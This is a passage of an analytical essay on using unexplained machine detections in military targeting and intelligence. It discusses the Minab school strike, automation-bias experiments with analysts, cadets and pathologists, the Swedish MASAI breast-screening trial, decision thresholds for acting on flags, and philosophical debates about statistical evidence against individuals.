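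The shortage of time began before the war. CNN's sources said that analysts had been unable to update all the information before the strikes started. The Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China, not on Iran's navy. Then President Trump made the navy one of the main targets, and entries that had been harmless while nobody planned to use them suddenly needed updating. The military's main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late. The Government Accountability Office had reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

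The people choosing targets apparently never saw the 2019 note, so it is not quite right to say, as some reports do, that the military ignored it. The analyst had followed up correctly and reached the right answer, but the tool that held the answer could not change the database or alert its users. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official target list. This counts against keeping the systems separate, because joining them, as Maven does, could have brought the note to the officer's screen.

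Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That seems right on the published facts, at least for the military as an institution. The officer who approved the strike may have acted reasonably on the information available, but the government had the correct information and could feasibly have passed it to that officer at any time in seven years.

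### Whether faster tools leave more time to check

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake at Minab. Software can compare thousands of satellite images to find new walls, and an internet search would have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps could identify doubtful ones for people to examine.

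Flagging targets that may be civilian is a good use for an unexplained detection, because a wrong flag does little harm. Suppose a program goes through 1,000 targets and flags 50 as possibly civilian without explaining why, and an analyst spends two hours checking each. If 49 of the flags are wrong and the other is the school, the military has spent 98 hours on false flags and delayed some strikes on buildings that cannot move, but it has found the school before striking it. The program should not cancel strikes by itself, since an enemy could protect a barracks by listing it online as a kindergarten, but it could hold a strike until an analyst had checked the target.

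Tools of this sort also affect what the legal duty requires. Checking every target against a country's school listings might not have been feasible with paper files, but once software can do it in seconds, a commander has little excuse for skipping the check.

The broader argument is that machines free people to check targets by taking over the routine work. Whether they do depends on how commanders use the hours saved. For example, a hypothetical team with 1,000 working hours a day that needs four hours to prepare a target and one to check it can handle 200 targets a day. If software cuts preparation to 15 minutes, the team can handle the same 200 targets and check each for nearly five hours, handle 800 with the same one-hour check, or handle 2,000 with a 15-minute check.

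Both militaries seem to have wanted more targets. The commander of Unit 8200 described people as a "bottleneck" in producing them. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the American systems are mainly used to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review them. Axios reported that by July, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly used up. Experiments have measured how time pressure affects people reviewing a machine's flags, but in these wars the militaries hurried partly by choice.

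Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so do not get them. He thought the greatest risk was that nobody checks the results afterwards. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake at Minab had happened, because "it was obviously old info". The military opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings that month. By 26 November the Pentagon had still not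 released them.

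## Experiments on how people review a machine's flags

Neither Israel nor the United States has published how often its officers rejected a machine's suggestion in Gaza or Iran. In experiments, researchers know the right answers, so they can measure how well people review such suggestions. Participants face lower stakes than an officer choosing targets, and no enemy is trying to fool the software, but several studies have used soldiers, cadets or imagery analysts.

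### What people miss when a machine shows them where to look

Even a correct cue can do harm if the analyst looks at the marked object and misses a more important one nearby. The compromise is based on the assumption that a cue to an analyst is nearly harmless, since a wrong one wastes only a look, so it doesn't account for this harm.

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, ran an experiment for the US Army with 16 people, eight of them military. In a virtual-reality room, participants searched images of hilly terrain for hidden tanks, soldiers and land mines. For half the targets, an arrow pointed towards the object and turned into a frame once the object came into view. Some scenes also contained a nuclear device, which never had an arrow and which participants were told to report ahead of everything else.

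The arrows helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from the nuclear device. Participants found expected objects more often than unexpected ones regardless of priority, so telling them that the device mattered most did not solve the problem. The problem was somewhat smaller when the markings were attached to objects in the scene than when they were fixed in place on the display.

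A later doctoral thesis, Nicoll's *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024), suggests that expectation is the main factor. Nicoll built a video game in which people watched over a scene and clicked on any threat they saw. Cues marked the common threats but never the rare ones. In two of the three experiments, the rare threat appeared only once, and people with helpful cues missed it more often than people with no cues. In the other, the rare threat appeared repeatedly, and the results showed only a trend in the same direction, probably because participants had learned to look for it.

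US Army researchers found almost no such effect in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022). Forty soldiers guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality. They judged from camouflage whether an approaching soldier was a friend or an enemy, and also reported any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. Software highlighted the approaching soldier and, by mistake, about a third of the civilians in the street. The highlighting made little difference to how often participants noticed the person in the window. But they had been watching for that person from the start, so the task was quite unlike finding an unexpected nuclear device.

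An imagery analyst clearing a queue of flags is closer to the participants in these experiments than one who has an afternoon for a single picture and can search it again after looking at the marked spot. Suppose, with invented figures, that a batch of images contains 20 missile launchers, which the software cues, and 2 important objects that nobody expects. The cues raise the share of launchers that analysts find from 70% to 90%, a gain of 4 launchers, but lower the share of unexpected objects they find from 60% to 40%, an average loss of 0.4 objects. The cues are therefore worth having unless one unexpected object matters more than ten launchers, as a nuclear device might. An agency that measured only precision would not notice the loss, because precision is calculated only from what the software flagged.

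### Explanations for imagery analysts

One possible remedy for analysts following a machine too readily is to show them more of how it reached its answer. Hood (2023) tested this in *The Devil You Don't Know*, a study for the National Intelligence University that recruited 75 imagery analysts, of whom 47 finished. They counted four-door cars in four blurry satellite images, with help from what they believed was an AI. One group saw only the AI's suggested count. The other got a table of results from six models and a short lesson on using two statistics to pick the best one. The group with the table made 3.94 errors on average, compared with 6.06 for the other group.

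The greater accuracy of the analysts with the table is weak evidence that explanations help, because the table explained very little. Its two statistics describe how well a model fits its data, not which cars it counted or why. The suggestions also had no real reasoning behind them, because Hood had generated them at random around the right answer. The analysts with the table did not keep significantly closer to the suggestions than the others did, so greater trust in the AI probably does not explain their better results.

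The participants may simply have looked harder at the picture. In Hood's sample image, the six models counted between 4 and 26 cars, so anyone who saw that much disagreement had good reason to count the cars themselves. If this is what happened, an agency might get the same benefit by showing analysts where several detectors disagree, even if nobody can explain any of the detectors.

In a second experiment, 124 current and former business analysts and editors from NGA counted mistakes in written passages. Half of them could choose the format of the AI's advice. People with a choice did as well as those Hood had assigned to the table, whichever format they picked. They were also much more likely to finish (89% compared with 45%), which makes the accuracy results hard to interpret, since the people who finished without being given a choice may have been unusually diligent. Hood also reports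 the same two averages, 3.30 and 3.90, both for errors and for how much people felt they had relied on the AI, so at least one of these pairs is probably a reporting mistake.

Hood reports contradictory findings on whether analysts dislike an AI that explains more. The fuller format lowered dislike according to the results of the first experiment, but raised it according to the key findings and the discussion, so the study can't settle the question. Participants' choices are better evidence, and 68% took the plain number when they had a choice.

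Later research gives some reason to trust professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did work like their own, three studies found much weaker evidence of the bias and four found none. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to check. That would be reassuring about intelligence analysts in general, but an analyst whose manager counts the flags they clear has much the same incentive as an online worker paid by the task.

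Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can also increase misplaced trust in a machine's output, especially among people who know little about AI, according to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The most effective designs, according to the review, make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

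### Seconds to decide

Kahn and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on automation bias in a military group. In May 2025 they tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. That is at most half the time Israeli officers said they spent on each target in Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues doubt that account. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

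In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, adjusted for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The cadets also changed their answers more often when they were told that their adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when they were told that testing was still under way (4.6%). This information made almost no difference to the public. The results support putting a model's accreditation on NGA's labels, at least for readers with some training.

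West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but Kahn and colleagues cannot prove that this explains the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. In untimed practice rounds they were right 77% of the time, while the public was right 52% of the time, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their answers. Adjusting statistically for practice scores should remove some of this problem, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

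Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to count as rejections the cases where people already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. The analysis includes 516 trials, close to the roughly 524 expected if it covered every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, with advice in four of the nine conditions). Rejecting good advice is still a danger. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

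All the cadets worked under a time limit, so their results can't show how it affected them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) compared the same people with and without a time limit, though on a medical task. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half the images.

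| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Right alone, then wrong with a wrong AI | 19 of 280 estimates | 19 of 280 estimates |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight given to the AI's number | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. The AI misled experts equally often with and without the time limit. The errors were larger under time pressure, but this could be due to chance, since each group had only 19 cases. There is stronger evidence that experts moved further towards the AI's number when they were in a hurry. Some earlier studies also found that people rely on automation more when time is short, but others found that they rely on it less.

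The weights in the table come from treating each final estimate as roughly a weighted average of the expert's earlier number and the AI's. Suppose an analyst would count 20 vehicles at a base and the AI reports 50. The analyst would settle on about 32 with the weight for no time pressure (0.41), and about 34 with the weight for time pressure (0.48). This suggests that hurry is only a small part of the problem in intelligence work. The pathologists' screen also showed comparison images and the cells that the AI had detected, but these explanations did not remove the AI's influence.

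Some of that pull was sensible, because the AI made the experts more accurate on average. It moved them from the wrong side of 25% to the right side 29 times, and from the right side to the wrong side 38 times. No group repeated the task without the AI, so a few of those 38 changes may have occurred only because people are somewhat inconsistent when they judge the same image twice.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

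A common proposal is that reviewers should form their own judgment before they see the machine's. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) models several ways of working with an AI and assumes that people are drawn towards its answer only if they see it before judging. The pathologists' results count against a strict version of this assumption, because they had judged every image alone and still gave the AI nearly half the weight. But they had judged the images two weeks earlier and may well have forgotten their answers. The cadets saw the AI's advice right after answering, with a reminder of what they had said, and seldom changed their minds.

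A first judgment therefore probably protects reviewers best if they write it down just before the machine's answer appears. This is a guess, because the two tasks were very different and neither experiment compared one order with the other. Even if it gives no protection, the written judgment lets a supervisor see how often the machine changed an analyst's mind and, if the correct answer later becomes known, whether the changes were for the better.

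The method works less well for flags than for estimates. An analyst who opens an image because software flagged it already knows that the software found something. The agency can hide what the software found and where, but it cannot hide the flag if the queue contains only flagged images.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that an unexplained score can safely direct experts comes from medicine. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one in which a neural network gave each scan a risk score. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, scans with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. The software also marked suspicious areas on the scans,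 according to Lund University, but the radiologists could not fully explain the score.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single reader. That means about 110 readings per 100 scans instead of 200, or 45% fewer. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the measured reduction in reading workload as 44.2%.

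| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers missed at screening and diagnosed later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The results on missed cancers took longer because researchers had to wait up to two years for those cancers to appear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported that the rate of missed cancers was 12% lower with AI. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they did. So the trial showed that reading with AI is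 not much worse at avoiding missed cancers, but not that it is better.

In a group of about 53,000 women, the AI procedure found roughly 75 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared later. Many of the extra cancers would presumably not have been found until a later screening, and a few might never have caused harm. A European panel argues in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Screening programmes in Germany and Denmark also found more cancers with AI, though they did not assign women at random.

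The trial succeeded in large part because a radiologist still read every scan. Scans with a low score had one reader instead of two, so someone could still notice a cancer that the network had missed. In intelligence work, an image without a flag may get no reader at all. The compromise limits how an agency may use a detection but doesn't require anyone to review unflagged images.

Gommers and colleagues could count misses as well as false alarms in both groups, because women whose cancers the screening had missed were diagnosed later. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an earlier safety check, after the first 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was enough to show that detection had not declined.

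An agency could come close to these conditions for ships in a well-patrolled strait or aircraft at a known base, where later pictures or patrols show what was there. It could randomly assign some areas to the new procedure and others to the old one, and compare the results. It could not do this for a covert network, whose members may never be identified. An adversary, unlike a tumour, might also change its appearance to deceive the software, so even a good result for ships would need repeating.

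### Hiding the score and reading the rest

In the MASAI trial, radiologists who saw the software's marks cleared healthy women at the same rate as radiologists working without AI. This is good evidence that showing experts a machine's marks need not cause more false positives. But the trial tested the whole procedure, which also sent high-risk scans to two readers, so the results don't show how much of the gain in cancer detection came from the marks.

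In another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. A scan that the AI scored above a fixed threshold went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this found more cancers than conventional reading did. Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI worked about as well as keeping both, and found 4% more cancers.

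Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second matters more when the second is confirming a detection than when they are looking for something new. In the earlier invented case of 100 tips, an analyst who was not swayed by the tips confirmed 9 real ships and between 4 and 5 false ones. If a second, equally skilled analyst must also confirm each ship without knowing the first answer, and the two make unrelated errors, about 8 real ships and 0.2 false ones remain. A second analyst who knows the first answer and goes along with it removes almost none of the false ones, much as the Detroit witness added little to a face match. In practice, hiding the answer would help less because a wave that looks like a hull may fool both analysts.

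Agencies could also mix random unflagged images into the queue without telling analysts which ones they are. Analysts could then no longer assume that the software had flagged every image they received, and the agency would learn something about what the software misses. Suppose one unflagged image in 10,000 contains something important. An analyst who looked at 1,000 of them a day, for ten seconds each, would spend under three hours a day and usually find nothing. Over 30 days, the analyst would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one important image, but might not recognise what it shows in ten seconds.

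None of these experiments tested such a mixture, and it could do some harm. If one in ten flagged images is worth reporting, adding an equal number of random images lowers the rate to about one in twenty. The Army researchers point to medical studies in which people with computer aids stopped searching too soon, especially when there was seldom anything to find. An agency could counter this by planting images that contain known objects, which would also show how often its analysts miss them. Nicoll's results suggest that the planted objects should vary. Analysts who learn to expect a hidden launcher may get better at finding launchers but still miss kinds of objects that were never planted.

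## How stakes should set the required level of understanding

An agency can run experiments to measure how often its reviewers confirm real objects and how often they confirm false ones. With those rates, the precision of its flags and an estimate of the harm mistakes would do, it can calculate which uses a flag is good enough for. The calculation requires the probability that a flag is correct but no explanation of the flag, so it also helps to show what an explanation is for.

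### The threshold for acting

A person who receives a flag can act on it or ignore it. Let p be the probability that the flag is right, C the cost of acting on a false flag and M the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting is a mistake only if the flag is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Ignoring the flag is a mistake only if it is true, so that has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is better when p × M > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

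p > C / (C + M)

The earlier test for following a tip, p × v > c + (1 − p) × h, is the same rule with the terms grouped differently. C is then the resources a look uses plus the harm the look does if the tip is wrong (c + h), and M is the value of a find minus those resources (v − c).

In an invented example, a detector flags 200 objects along a coast as mobile missile launchers. Forty are real, so the precision is 20%.

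| Use of the flag | C | M | Probability needed | Is 20% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look with another sensor | 1 | 50 | About 2% | Yes |
| Report to decision-makers | 20 | 20 | 50% | No |
| Strike | 500 | 50 | About 91% | No |

Looking at every flagged object wastes 160 looks, for a loss of 160, whereas ignoring the flags would mean a loss of 40 × 50, or 2,000. Reporting every flag would mean a loss of 160 × 20, or 3,200, whereas withholding them all would mean a loss of only 800. With these values, the rule gives the same result as the compromise, which lets the agency use the flags as cues but not in reports or strikes.

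Correct decisions can also lead to losses. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example that assigns a loss of 95 to an undetected disease, 5 to an unneeded intervention, and 15 to a disease that doctors detect and treat, because the patient may still die and treatment has its own burdens. M is therefore 80 rather than 95, and the threshold is about 6% instead of 5%. The correction matters more for a strike. If hitting a real launcher also kills bystanders, at a loss of 30, M falls from 50 to 20 and the threshold rises to 96%. If the loss from bystander deaths reaches 50, M is zero, and even certainty about the launcher doesn't justify the strike.

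### How strong the follow-up must be

Suppose a detector flags 200 objects as launchers, and 40 of them are real. Reviewers examine a new picture of each object and confirm 36 of the real launchers (90%) and 8 of the 160 false ones (5%). A confirmed flag is then right about 82% of the time, which is accurate enough for a report but not for a strike.

Odds make it easier to see how strong a check must be. The flags start at odds of 1 to 4. The check confirms real launchers 18 times as often as false ones (90 / 5), so a confirmation multiplies the odds by 18, to 4.5 to 1. Acting is worthwhile when the odds exceed C / M, which is 1 for reporting and 10 for a strike. A confirmation must therefore multiply the odds by more than 4 to justify reporting these flags, and by more than 40 to justify a strike.

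Now suppose the reviewers know about the flag and lean towards it, confirming 95% of the real launchers (38) and 40% of the false ones (64). A confirmed flag is then right only about 37% of the time, which isn't enough even for a report, and the strength of the check falls from 18 to about 2.4. These reviewers also find two more real launchers than the independent ones did, so a manager who counted only the real launchers found would think they were doing a better job.

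A check isn't always worth making. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Doctors withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the upper one, and test first in between. The same method works for reporting the launchers. If p is the probability that a flag marks a real launcher, dropping the flag has an expected loss of 20p, and reporting it unchecked has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − p). Suppose a check by the independent reviewers adds a loss of 1. They then miss 10% of real launchers and report 5% of false ones, which adds 2p + (1 − p), for a total of 2 + p. Checking has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 11% and 86%.

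This shows a gap in the compromise, which always requires follow-up before an unexplained detection goes into finished work. If a detector really is right 95% of the time and a false report does no more harm than a missed detection, the check takes more effort than it is worth. The only reason to check anyway is that the agency might be wrong about the 95%.

### What understanding adds to a probability

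Multiplying both C and M by 100 leaves the threshold unchanged, so higher stakes don't automatically require a higher probability. But they make an error in the probability 100 times as harmful. The agency should then be willing to spend more on checking its figure, and this is the main reason serious uses require more understanding.

The uses also differ in how large an error they can tolerate. In the example, the detector's flags would still be worth a look even if it were right only 3% of the time instead of 20%. Now suppose the agency wants to strike and has a second independent reviewer check each confirmed flag. If the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, the probability that the flag is correct rises to almost 99%, above the 91% needed. But a true figure of 90% would be too low for a strike, and few track records for rare targets are good enough to distinguish 90% from 99%.

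A track record can mislead when conditions change. Suppose the agency moves the detector to another coast, where only 2 of its 200 flags are real. At 1% precision, even cueing isn't worthwhile, because the agency spends 198 on wasted looks to avoid losses of 100. A flag confirmed by the same independent check now has about a 15% chance of being real, down from 82% on the first coast, although the reviewers are just as skilled. The agency would eventually notice the wasted looks, but someone who knew that the detector tended to mistake fuel trucks for launchers, and that the second coast had an oil port, could have predicted the problem.

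In a well-known medical case that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, a program learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the program to decide whom to send home would have removed the care that kept those patients alive. The researchers found the problem because they could read the program's rules. They also had a more accurate neural network, but chose not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or a worse one, without anyone being able to see it.

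Understanding also helps an agency spot errors that two checks share. Suppose 4 of the 8 false launchers that the first reviewer confirmed were inflatable decoys, good enough to fool anyone who looks at the picture. A second reviewer removes nearly all the other mistakes but keeps the decoys. A launcher that both reviewers confirm then has about an 89% probability of being real, instead of 99%, and 89% is just below the threshold for a strike. A heat sensor might catch the decoys, because they have no engines. To choose that sensor, the agency has to know that the detector and both reviewers were judging by shape, but it doesn't need to know how the neural network works inside.

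A person who is told only that he scored 0.93 can deny it but has nothing specific to answer. Courts may hold that people have a claim to reasons, as the CJEU did for air passengers, but reasons also help the agency. If a man is told that he was flagged because his phone often called a suspect, he can reply that he bought it second-hand last week, and the agency can check.

### Grades of understanding

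What people know about a machine's output can be graded, and each grade includes the one before.

1. A tested track record. Someone has measured the error rates on cases with known answers, in conditions like those in which the agency uses the system.
2. Known failure modes. The users also know what the system tends to get wrong and can recognise when that might be happening.
3. Reasons for the single case. Someone can state what it is about this object or this person that supports the judgment.

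Even when nobody can interpret a system, testers can learn its track record and how it fails. Reasons to believe a particular detection can come from an explanation of the output or from follow-up, such as a photograph of a launcher with its missile raised.

A rough track record is enough for aiming a camera, provided it shows the precision isn't as low as 1 or 2%. Reports need a record from similar conditions and the known failure modes, because without them readers can't judge how much to discount a detection. Action against a person should require reasons specific to the case. The arithmetic supports the first two requirements but only part of the last, since a detector with an excellent record could pass the 91% threshold without anyone giving a reason. Philosophers disagree about whether passing it that way would be enough.

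### Whether a track record can be enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never required doctors to know how a treatment works before they use it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Doctors have also harmed patients with treatments that seemed well explained, because the theories behind them were wrong. London thinks carefully testing how accurate a system is for a particular task matters more than having an explanation of how it works.

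Durán and Jongsma, in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), defend a related view called computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the process behind it is reliable, and they can judge its reliability without seeing inside the algorithm. The evidence includes tests of the software, whether its results survive small changes in the inputs or assumptions, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge of the subject. Durán and Jongsma treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for a doctor to act on an output, because the doctor still has to consider what would be best for the patient.

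Relying on a detector's record can prevent more mistakes than insisting on explanations. Suppose an opaque detector identifies launchers correctly 98% of the time, and an analyst who can give reasons does so 84% of the time. A commander who chose the analyst because of the reasons would make eight times as many mistakes, and people living near the wrongly identified objects would suffer the consequences. A British parliamentary committee took the opposite view in a 2018 report quoted by Blanchard and Taddeo. It considered an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unacceptable to deploy unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. Few human experts would pass that test, and it would keep the better detector out of use.

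But London's examples come from medicine, where researchers can test aspirin by comparing patients who take it with patients who don't. Intelligence agencies can rarely run similar tests of their predictions about people who may be planning violence, because attacks are few and, as Blanchard and Taddeo report, research has found no consistent profile of a terrorist. Another British committee warned in 2022 that even a properly measured accuracy rate may not reflect how a system performs once police are using it.

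An impressive accuracy figure can mean little. The start-up PredictifyMe claimed that its model could predict suicide attacks with 72% accuracy from 170 data points, and in 2015 it became a partner of the United Nations in assessing the safety of schools in Pakistan. Nobody could verify the figure, and the company collapsed soon afterwards. Even if the figure had been correct, it would not have been the model's precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are real. In a population of a million that included 100 attackers, a model that recognised 72% of attackers and cleared 72% of everyone else would flag 72 attackers and about 280,000 other people.

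Reliabilism, taken seriously, is demanding. It would support reports based on a large-aircraft detector with a long record over similar airfields, but it would not support most programs that claim to identify dangerous individuals, because they have no established reliability. A requirement to explain each output would reject both. For objects, the track record seems the better test.

### Statistical evidence about one person

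Some philosophers think that a probability, however high, isn't enough by itself to justify action against an individual. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), a cab forces a woman off the road at night. She can't tell which company it belonged to, but Red Cab runs 60% of the cabs in town. A civil court only needs to find a claim more likely than not, and 60% would meet that standard. Yet most people think it would be unjust to make Red Cab pay on this evidence alone.

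Thomson's explanation is that the market-share evidence has no causal connection with what happened. A witness reports a red cab because the cab was red. Red Cab would have 60% of the market whichever company's driver had caused the accident. A 95% share would make it more probable that a Red Cab driver caused the accident, but the share would still have no causal connection with it.

In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), Enoch, Spectre and Fisher put a similar point in terms of sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. A belief about which company caused the accident is sensitive if it rests on the witness's testimony, but not if it rests on market share. They argue that sensitivity should matter to courts because of incentives, rather than for its own sake. If courts decided cases by market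 share, a Red Cab driver would gain much less by driving carefully, since the company might have to pay for accidents that other firms caused.

These arguments count against some unexplained detections but not others. A radar detection occurs because something reflected the microwaves, and without a ship there would probably be no bright spot. It has the same sort of connection to the fact as the witness's report, even if nobody can explain how the software separated the spot from the waves. Lavender reportedly scored people partly on traits that militants tend to share. A man who belonged to the wrong WhatsApp group but had never fought would have received much the same score as a fighter, so the score resembles the market share. A face match falls between the two, because the software responds to the culprit's actual face but would also have matched an innocent man who looked like him.

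An agency therefore has to know what a detector responds to before it can tell which kind of evidence it has. Knowing this requires more than a track record but much less than an explanation of each output. If a detector draws on everything the agency holds about a person, nobody may be able to tell whether it is responding to what the person did or to who they associate with.

Critics of Thomson's view can point to DNA matches, which courts treat as some of the best evidence there is, even though their weight lies in a statistic, the chance that a random person would match. Defenders of the view reply that the culprit's blood caused the match, which is true, but an unlucky stranger with the same profile would have matched too. The main difference between DNA and a face match may be how rare such strangers are. A court that applies a strict rule, accepting a witness who is right 70% of the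 time but refusing statistics that are right 95% of the time, will reach more wrong verdicts.

Courts may have good reason to accept that drawback, since a conviction blames someone for what they did. Opening a traveller's bag involves little blame, and a profile may be enough for that if the search is brief and polite. A strike on a suspected militant is a less clear case. War isn't punishment, and soldiers lawfully attack enemy fighters without proving any of them guilty. But the suspect can't appeal, and the argument from incentives is especially strong in his case. If an army attacks people because of whom they know and how often they change phones, staying out of the fighting no longer protects them. Even at the 91% threshold, about 90 of every 1,000 people attacked would be the wrong ones. Before attacking a particular man, someone should therefore have evidence about what he has done,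 even if the list he is on has an excellent record.

### When waiting is costly

An obvious objection is that urgent stakes increase the harm from waiting as well as the harm from error. Suppose the flagged launcher may be about to fire at a city, so the harm from ignoring it would be 5,000 rather than 50. The threshold for a strike falls from 91% to 9%, and a raw flag with a 20% chance of being right would meet it. This arithmetic is correct, and Strategic Air Command relied on similar reasoning when it started its bombers' engines on very weak evidence.

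Shortage of time alone has a limited effect. In the reporting example, checking was the best choice between 11% and 86%. If the check takes so long that a confirmed report loses half its value, that range shrinks to between 20% and 60%. The agency should then send out a 70% flag at once, although it would have checked it if there were more time. It still shouldn't send out a 40% flag unchecked, because below 50%, reporting a flag unchecked is worse than dropping it, no matter how little time there is.

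Urgency can lower that limit only by raising M, the harm from a missed threat. M is the easiest of the figures to inflate because nobody can measure the damage from an attack that didn't happen, as the FBI's claims about plots that never formed showed. M should also include only the loss that a strike would prevent and a milder step would not. If sounding the city's sirens would save most of the people there, the loss that depends on the strike might be 1,000 instead of 5,000. The threshold would then rise to 33%, and the raw flag would no longer meet it. Starting the bombers' engines lowered M for a missile launch in the same way.

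### The medical software grid

Medical regulators faced a similar question about software that helps diagnose and treat patients. *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of national regulators, sorts such software into four categories, with IV the most serious. The category depends on the patient's condition and how people use the software's output.

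| Patient's condition | Output used to treat or diagnose | Output used to guide the next step | Output used as background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Output used to treat or diagnose leads to action immediately or soon. Output used to guide the next step, including for triage, helps in choosing the next test or treatment. Background information doesn't lead to action soon. A program that diagnoses a skin lesion as malignant or benign is in category IV, while one that photographs the lesion to supplement a clinician's other information is in category III.

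The tiers of the compromise correspond roughly to the columns, but nothing in it corresponds to the rows. Adding rows would change how it treats cues. A program that scores high-risk people for colorectal cancer doesn't settle anyone's diagnosis, but IMDRF puts it in category III, the second most serious, because a wrong score can delay care for a deadly disease. By the same logic, software that chooses which images analysts examine for signs of a missile attack should undergo stricter testing than software that looks for unlicensed fishing boats, though both only direct attention.

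The category doesn't depend on whether anyone can explain the output. IMDRF says transparency still matters within each category, since users who know an algorithm's limits are better able to question its results. Its supplement, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), sorts software by whether users can evaluate its logic fully, as with a decision tree; partly, as with a program that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced it; or not at all. The regulators think how well users can evaluate the logic should affect how much supporting evidence they expect. They presumably want more testing for an opaque program, which is close to London's position.

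The grid also bears on the objection about urgency. A condition can be treated as critical because users may lack the time to reflect on the output, and the supplement suggests asking whether they have time to review the basis for it. A shortage of time therefore favours a higher category. An officer can still act on less evidence in an emergency, but someone must have studied the detector's failures months earlier, because the officer can't investigate them in four minutes.

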